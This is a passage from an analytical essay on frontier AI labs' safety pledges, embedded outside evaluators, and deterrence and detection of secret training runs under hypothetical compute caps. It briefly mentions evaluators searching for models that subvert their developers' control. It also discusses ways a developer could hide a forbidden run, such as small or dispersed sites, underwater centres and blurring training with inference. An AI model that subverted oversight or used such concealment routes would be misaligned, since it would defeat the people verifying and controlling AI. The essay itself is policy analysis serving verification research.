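One careless rival is likewise enough to trigger OpenAI's clause, but the clause limits how far safeguards can fall in response. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 2. The clause might allow OpenAI to go down to 5 if it could show that this added little risk, but never to 2. A third developer with the same clause could not go down to 2 either. Because OpenAI has promised to announce any such adjustment, outsiders should be able to see when it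 gives a rival's conduct as the reason.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. Suppose thieves want a dangerous model and could use either A's or B's. Guarding its own model costs A 10, and a theft of either model would cost it 50. If B guards its model, A can prevent the theft by guarding its own, which is worth the 10. If B does not, the thieves can take B's model, and anything A spends on guarding is wasted. B's failure to guard its model therefore removes A's reason to guard its own, so these failures are complements too, even if A and B sell to entirely different customers.

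Anthropic combines both arguments in explaining its new policy. It warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

### What the withdrawals and late reports show

Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it ended its pause pledge because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, since the company itself gives it as a reason. But Anthropic also says that the situation in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on "has not yet arisen". It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, as company A does when it doubts that B will keep its promise.

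A company's own explanation for loosening a promise can also flatter it, because competition is a more respectable reason than impatience. Anthropic also had reasons that would apply even if it had no competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in a critical essay, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the changes, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake. Anthropic now calls a fixed list of controls for future models overly rigid.

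People also disagree about how much the company withdrew. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions had always warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the post at the forum LessWrong objected that Anthropic had presented the policy as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. The answer affects rivals' expectations as well as Anthropic's reputation. Rivals that had taken the pledge literally now have reason to expect less restraint from Anthropic, but the new version told little to those that had always read it as conditional.

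The conditional clauses did not simply spread from one company to the next. An earlier version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had warned that Google's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. Google left the warning out of the September 2025 version and did not restore it in April 2026, two months after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. Copying would not explain why Google removed its warning a few months before Anthropic gave its own clause a larger role.

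Late safety reports are a smaller kind of lapse, and several occurred in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its safety report about three weeks later. On 14 April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. The companies' explanations do not support the idea that one lapse encouraged the next, although the order of events is consistent with it. Google described its release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Neither company pointed to the other's lapse. The same sequence would have occurred if each company had hurried to release its models for its own reasons.

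OpenAI published its clause about competitors one day after releasing GPT-4.1. The Decoder noted that this came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews, though automated testing could account for some of the time saved. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

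In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching the third. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require the fourth level. Its changelog dates the decision not to keep the promise to March 2025 and gives a technical reason, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups, with no mention of competitors. A rival's conduct may still have affected how much anyone at Anthropic wanted the change, but there is no sign of this in the published record.

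### Promises that rivals matched

Restraint can also spread, as in the two-company example, where A gains by keeping its promise if B keeps one. Governments can make restraint easier to sustain by binding every company. GovAI says the frameworks that followed Anthropic's provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If the penalty for breaking such a law is large enough, a company no longer has to guess what its rivals will do.

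A faster case came in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. By the end of the month, both companies had joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes this voluntary agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

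The two companies carried out their pledges differently. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute these in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

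OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, which all study AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within the agreed access.

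These pilots are narrower than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment.

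The accord's signatories were still setting deadlines on December 3, when they met officials and agreed on the dates below, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Promise | When companies made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | September | Under way with METR since October |
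| OpenAI: the same | September | Agreements for narrower pilots |
| Accord: external auditor to monitor model safety | September | Due by 31 December |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | September | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: board committee to review compliance | September | Companies "aim" for 31 January 2027 |

### Alarm, pressure and imitation

Companies can adopt the same restraint at the same time because the same events frighten them. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI had each paused some of their testing or training because of what they had found in their own systems. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* also reports that in a July essay Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Rubio-Licht (2026),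 in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a standards body before the September pledges.

Shared alarm can explain why all these companies were willing to accept more scrutiny. It explains less well why Altman chose the same form of scrutiny as Amodei, just after Amodei proposed it. It seems clear that Anthropic influenced at least what OpenAI was prepared to announce.

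Public pressure could have had that influence even if restraint remained just as burdensome. Once Anthropic had invited evaluators in, a competitor that refused to do so would have looked as though it had something to hide. Pledges would then be complements, because one company's pledge would make its rivals' silence more embarrassing. But this pressure rewards making a pledge more than carrying it out, which would fit the gap between Altman's words in September and OpenAI's terms in November.

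Political pressure is harder to separate from the rest. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding regulation, so companies may have signed partly to influence the rules or avoid stricter ones. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* presents OpenAI as admitting that politics had forced it to act, but the sentence it quotes shows only that OpenAI linked the pilots to its commitments under the accord. The same article mentions that California sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The lawsuit cannot have started the negotiations, because Transluce had announced its agreement on 13 November, before that week began.

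How much a company gives up by making these promises also matters. NDTV describes companies as presenting outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down. If so, a company that admits evaluators loses some secrecy but few customers, and it can do so even if its rivals don't. Anthropic and OpenAI tried to protect that secrecy. Reuters had reported that both sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. The spread of such pledges is therefore weak evidence that a promise to delay a profitable model would spread.

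On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes this to the model's risks. Google may have found the decision easier because its competitors were also being cautious, but concern about the model alone could also explain it. It would be clearer that a company was matching its rivals if it delayed a model while they did, then released it soon after one of them stopped waiting, with no new safety findings in between.

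Outside evaluators could still make more demanding promises easier to keep. Company A in the example needs to be more than 60% sure of B before it keeps its promise, and a credible report from inside B could give it that confidence. Anthropic's commitment to match careful rivals has a stricter condition, since it requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model. Reports on Anthropic and OpenAI alone would not meet that condition if Google or a Chinese developer also had such a model.

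## A secret training run under an agreed limit

Unlike a developer that drops a public promise, one that secretly breaks an agreed limit might avoid blame because its rivals are also suspects. Suppose governments have capped the amount of computing used to train any one AI model. Signs of a larger run appear, such as unexplained electricity use, a leaked document or a model with abilities that its declared training cannot explain. If several developers could have done it, their reputations may affect whom investigators suspect.

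The limit is hypothetical, although researchers have drafted several versions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of these cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, with caps ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a much-debated way to enforce restraint through sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would disable any rival AI project that threatened to give its owner overwhelming power or to escape human control. Expecting this, states would avoid such projects.

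The saboteur would begin with spying and covert interference, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical strikes and finally threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to lose its project if even one rival considers the risk unacceptable. They also recommend inspections and agreement on which act would provoke which response.

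In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that this arrangement lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a rival might train a model in a concealed data centre or spread the work over many sites. Even if other countries can see the project, they may misjudge how capable the AI is. Sabotage could also provoke a war. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

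MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superhuman AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary.

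*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal, replying that many of these dangers come from the race itself. It argues that vague limits can deter, as they do when states threaten to respond to cyberattacks, and that states can clarify them through continuing talks. It also says that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

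That is plausible, since a developer that expects to lose its project has reason to give up even if it doesn't know who will destroy it. But it has to think sabotage is likely. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training is unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to conceal. A developer that blames a ruined run on bad luck has little reason to give up.

How much blame dilution protects A depends on whether the saboteur needs to know whose run it is. In the early stages it may not, because disabling the right data centre stops the run no matter who is paying for it. B's bad reputation then protects A only if it leads the saboteur to search the wrong site. Threatening a country's other assets does require knowing which country is responsible.

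### Finding a run and its owner

How hard a forbidden run is to find depends on the limit. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each chip works at 40% of that speed, clusters of different sizes would reach the proposed limits in roughly these times:

| Size of cluster | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
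|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reveal most sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that is easy to see. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure relies on a single study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. So under the lowest limit, a site too small for satellites to recognise could complete a forbidden run in about a month.

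These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Sales records help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to remain untraced.

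The sea is a less promising hiding place. According to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, only a well-resourced state could train a model on 100,000 H100s under water, and only with high costs and long delays. The main obstacle is maintenance. Meta had an interruption roughly every three hours when it trained a Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and technicians can't easily replace a faulty cable inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The need for submarine cables and pressure vessels would also narrow the list of suspects. But Teague and colleagues warn that underwater microphones would be of limited use in identifying a site's owner. They also cite the 2022 explosions at the Nord Stream gas pipelines as evidence that responsibility for underwater events is hard to establish.

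A violator may not need a hidden site. The largest data centre by computing capacity that Epoch AI, a research institute, has catalogued is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s. At the speed assumed above, it could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a state controlling data centres could blur the distinction between training and inference (running a finished model for its users). A violator could also divide the training among several ordinary-looking sites.

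Investigators who find the data center used for a secret training run may still not know which developer used it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing they use. For example, Amazon owns a site in Indiana that Epoch AI links to Anthropic, and Oracle owns one in Texas that it links to OpenAI. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that the rental arrangement for a particular site is "sometimes secret".

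People inside a project can often provide evidence that satellites cannot. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with research restrictions, including interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers. An American financial regulator has paid over $2 billion in such rewards since 2010. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers could remain useful even if a developer spread its training over small clusters. Scher also suggests short-notice inspections like those the Chemical Weapons Convention permits, although no member has ever demanded one.

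The number of suspects is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as probably having the most computing capacity, but does not yet cover the leading Chinese developers. Five cloud and technology companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that most of the world's capacity probably goes to users other than the frontier labs. Some of those users might be able to conduct a training run near the lower limits.

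### Six suspects

Suppose only six developers, A to F, could conduct a forbidden run, and each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. At most one conducts a run each year. The evidence points to the culprit after 70% of runs and to each of the other five after 6%. A year without a run has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is equally likely to point to any of the six. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

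Over 10,000 such years, A would conduct 200 runs, and the evidence would correctly point to A after 140 of them. It would also point to A after 60 runs by the other five and in about 73 false alarms. When the evidence points to A, suspicion of A is 140 out of 273, or about 51%. The table shows how this changes if either B alone or all six actors become more likely to conduct a run.

| Chance of a run each year | Evidence points to A after A's run | After another developer's run | After no run | Suspicion of A |
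|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for each | 140 | 60 | 73 | 51% |
| 10% for B, 2% for the others | 140 | 108 | 67 | 44% |
| 10% for each | 700 | 300 | 33 | 68% |

Suppose a punisher acts against an actor only when its suspicion of that actor is above 50%. If each of the six actors has a 2% chance of a secret training run, the punisher will act on evidence against A. It won't act on that evidence if only B's chance rises to 10%, but it will if all six chances rise to 10%. It will act on evidence against B in all three cases.

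As with the four suspects, false alarms explain why suspicion is higher when everyone violates more. Without false alarms, suspicion would be 70% in the top and bottom rows and 56% in the middle row.

In this example suspicion starts barely above the threshold for punishment, so a small rise in B's chance of a run, from 2% to about 3.3%, is enough to protect A. The other five won't necessarily raise their chances to 10% in response. If they would conduct more runs when safe from punishment, each would settle at about 2.7%, where suspicion is back at 50% and the punisher acts on some of the evidence but not all of it. The chance that somebody conducts a run in a given year then rises from 12% to about 23.5%, with B adding eight percentage points and the other five together adding about three and a half.

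False alarms also keep secret training runs from disappearing, because the punisher would stop acting on the evidence if every developer's chance of starting one fell below about 1.9%.

Better evidence again shrinks the effect. If whistleblowers help investigators identify the right developer after 95% of runs and each wrong one after only 1%, suspicion of A is about 69% whether B's chance of a run is 2% or 10%.

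The 50% bar is right only if acting against an innocent developer does as much harm as acting against a guilty one does good. Someone who thinks a forbidden run could end in catastrophe may accept far more mistakes. If stopping a real run were worth nine times as much as avoiding a mistaken attack, the bar would be 10%, and B's conduct would protect nobody. But the punisher would then attack the wrong developer, or respond to a run that never happened, almost half the time, even if each of the six had only a 2% chance of a run.

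### Several runs at once

Treating the runs as mutually exclusive makes little difference when they are rare. If six developers decided independently, and each had a 2% chance of conducting a secret run in a given year, the chance that two or more would do so that year is 0.6%. At 10% each, it is 11%. Training also takes weeks or months, so two runs are more likely to overlap than two brief cyberattacks.

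Investigators can treat each secret cluster as a separate case if the evidence about each run is independent, as Baliga and colleagues require for simultaneous attacks. Proof that B owned one cluster would then not clear A of owning another, and blame would be diluted only among the suspects for the same cluster.

B's guilt could even count against A. Suppose investigators discover that B broke the limit because a new training method had made large runs much more valuable. If A and the others also know about the method, investigators should suspect all of them more. The bottom row of the table shows this case, with suspicion of A rising to 68%.

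Some evidence shows only the total amount of illicit computing. If a million chips are missing and investigators prove that B has them all, A looks less guilty. But if they can trace only half of them to B, someone else must have the rest, and the proof against B does little to help A.

### Punishers who are also suspects

The cyberattack model has a single punisher that knows it is not one of the attackers. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each be watching for violations while the other suspected it of committing them.

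A government that knows its own developers are innocent can rule them out as suspects. Suppose B's government is sure that B did not conduct the run. When the evidence points to A, B's government suspects A with about 55% confidence, even if B's reputation has lowered everyone else's suspicion of A to 44%. B's recklessness therefore does not protect A from B's own government. However, that government may need other governments' support before attacking A, and they may not believe its claim that B is innocent.

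In the basic model, the punisher always loses by hitting an innocent party, but a government might gain from sabotaging an innocent rival. If slowing a competitor is worth the risk of retaliation, the government has reason to sabotage it even without suspecting a violation. This removes both blame dilution and deterrence, because A will face sabotage whether or not it keeps to the limit. MIRI describes war games in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects while both continued at a slower pace. There were only a few exercises, but this is what one would expect if sabotage doesn't depend on what the other side has done.

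Dilution also protects A less when several governments could punish it. Suppose three governments would act at 40%, 50% and 60% suspicion. If suspicion of A falls from 51% to 44%, only the second government is deterred, and A still has to fear the first. However, each government may wait for another to act, since whoever attacks a data centre risks starting a war.

### Countries that answer for their companies

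A punisher may hold a government responsible for every developer in its country. It then has to identify only the country, and B's conduct can have the opposite effect. Suppose A, B, C and D are in one country, and E and F are in another. When the evidence points to A, the suspicion that someone in A's country conducted the run is as follows:

| Chance of a run each year | Suspicion of A | Suspicion of A's country |
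|---|---|---|
| 2% for each | 51% | 64% |
| 10% for B, in the same country | 44% | 71% |
| 10% for E, in the other country | 44% | 56% |

Because B is more willing to violate the limit, A is less suspect but their country is more so. A reckless developer abroad still lowers suspicion of the country somewhat, but not below 50%. In all three cases, the punisher would act against A's country after 88% of A's runs, because it would act on evidence pointing to any of the four developers there.

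This gives the government a reason to restrain all four. But A may still take the risk if the punishment falls mainly on other people. MIRI points out that private companies drive AI development and that governments may hesitate to interfere for fear of losing the race.

It may also be unclear which government should be held responsible for a run. Epoch AI's catalogue includes two large data centres in Malaysia. If an American or Chinese developer rented one of them for a forbidden run, investigators would have to decide whether to blame Malaysia or the developer's home country.

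### Runs that finish before anyone responds

In the basic model, a cyberattacker still faces punishment after a successful attack, but a developer that completed a sufficiently powerful AI might become too strong for anyone to punish. The deterrent would then be the chance that someone stops the training run in time.

Let V be the value of completing the run, k the cost of attempting it and r the chance that sabotage stops it. If the developer loses nothing else when sabotage succeeds, attempting the run is worthwhile when

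(1 − r) × V > k.

In the example with six suspects, a punisher that acts whenever the evidence points to A has a 70% chance of stopping A's run, assuming its sabotage is always in time and always works. A therefore attempts the run only if the prize is worth more than about 3.3 times the cost. If B's reputation makes the punisher ignore evidence against A, A attempts the run whenever the prize is worth more than the cost. So B's conduct changes A's decision only if the prize is worth between 1 and about 3.3 times the cost to A.

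The range narrows if the punisher often responds too late. If half the runs finish before it can respond, r is at most 35%, and B's conduct matters only when the prize is worth less than about 1.5 times the cost. A developer that expected to gain lasting dominance would go ahead in either case. MIRI similarly argues that threatening only to delay a rival is too weak a deterrent when the prize is that large. Threatening other assets as well would strengthen deterrence but also raise the risk of war.

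Estimates differ on how much time a punisher would have. Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating fully automated AI research as a line that rivals must not cross, and say that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They cite David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, as arguing that the gap could be only days or weeks. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This would give investigators more time and something easier to observe, but would also delay useful AI.

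If no one can respond in time, developers affect one another mainly through competitive pressure. That pressure may push A to start its own run, or discourage A from trying if A is sure that B will finish first.

### Open-weight models and a longer list of suspects

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Starting with a capable model takes less computing than starting from nothing, so more people could produce a dangerous model. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten examine therefore limits further training to 10²³ operations, a tenth of its limit for new models.

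Whether adding suspects reduces the suspicion on each one depends on whether investigators can recognise the newcomers' runs. The table below adds six developers to the original six. Each developer still has a 2% chance of a run, and the overall rate of false alarms in years without a run stays at 5%.

| Suspects | Suspicion of A when the evidence points to A |
|---|---|
| The original six | 51% |
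| Six more, whom investigators identify just as accurately | 60% |
| Six more with a 2% chance each, whose runs investigators always blame on one of the original six | 30% |
| Six more with a 0.2% chance each, whose runs investigators always blame on one of the original six | 48% |

If investigators can identify the newcomers, suspicion of A rises because the false alarms now point to twelve developers instead of six, and so to A less often. If investigators don't know that the newcomers exist, they blame the newcomers' runs on developers they do know. Even newcomers who are only a tenth as likely to conduct a run can then bring suspicion of A below 50%. (The percentages in the two lower rows are what a punisher should believe if it knows such developers might exist. One that overlooked them would stay at 51% and make more mistakes than it realised.)

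The newcomers might include a covert government project or a few academics breaking the rules, and Scher considers both alongside established companies. Investigators could monitor an established company's known chips and staff, but they would have to discover that a covert project existed before they could monitor it.

Open-weight models also make a surprising new ability weaker evidence of a secret training run, because the developer could have adapted a downloaded model within the limit or distilled a rival's. If these innocent explanations doubled the rate of false alarms to 10%, suspicion of A would fall from 51% to about 40%, even though the chance of anyone conducting a forbidden run hadn't changed.

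Evidence of how much computing a run used is harder to explain away. Someone with 1,000 H100s could adapt an existing model but would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. If investigators can show that a run was that large, they can rule out nearly all the small developers, however many there are.
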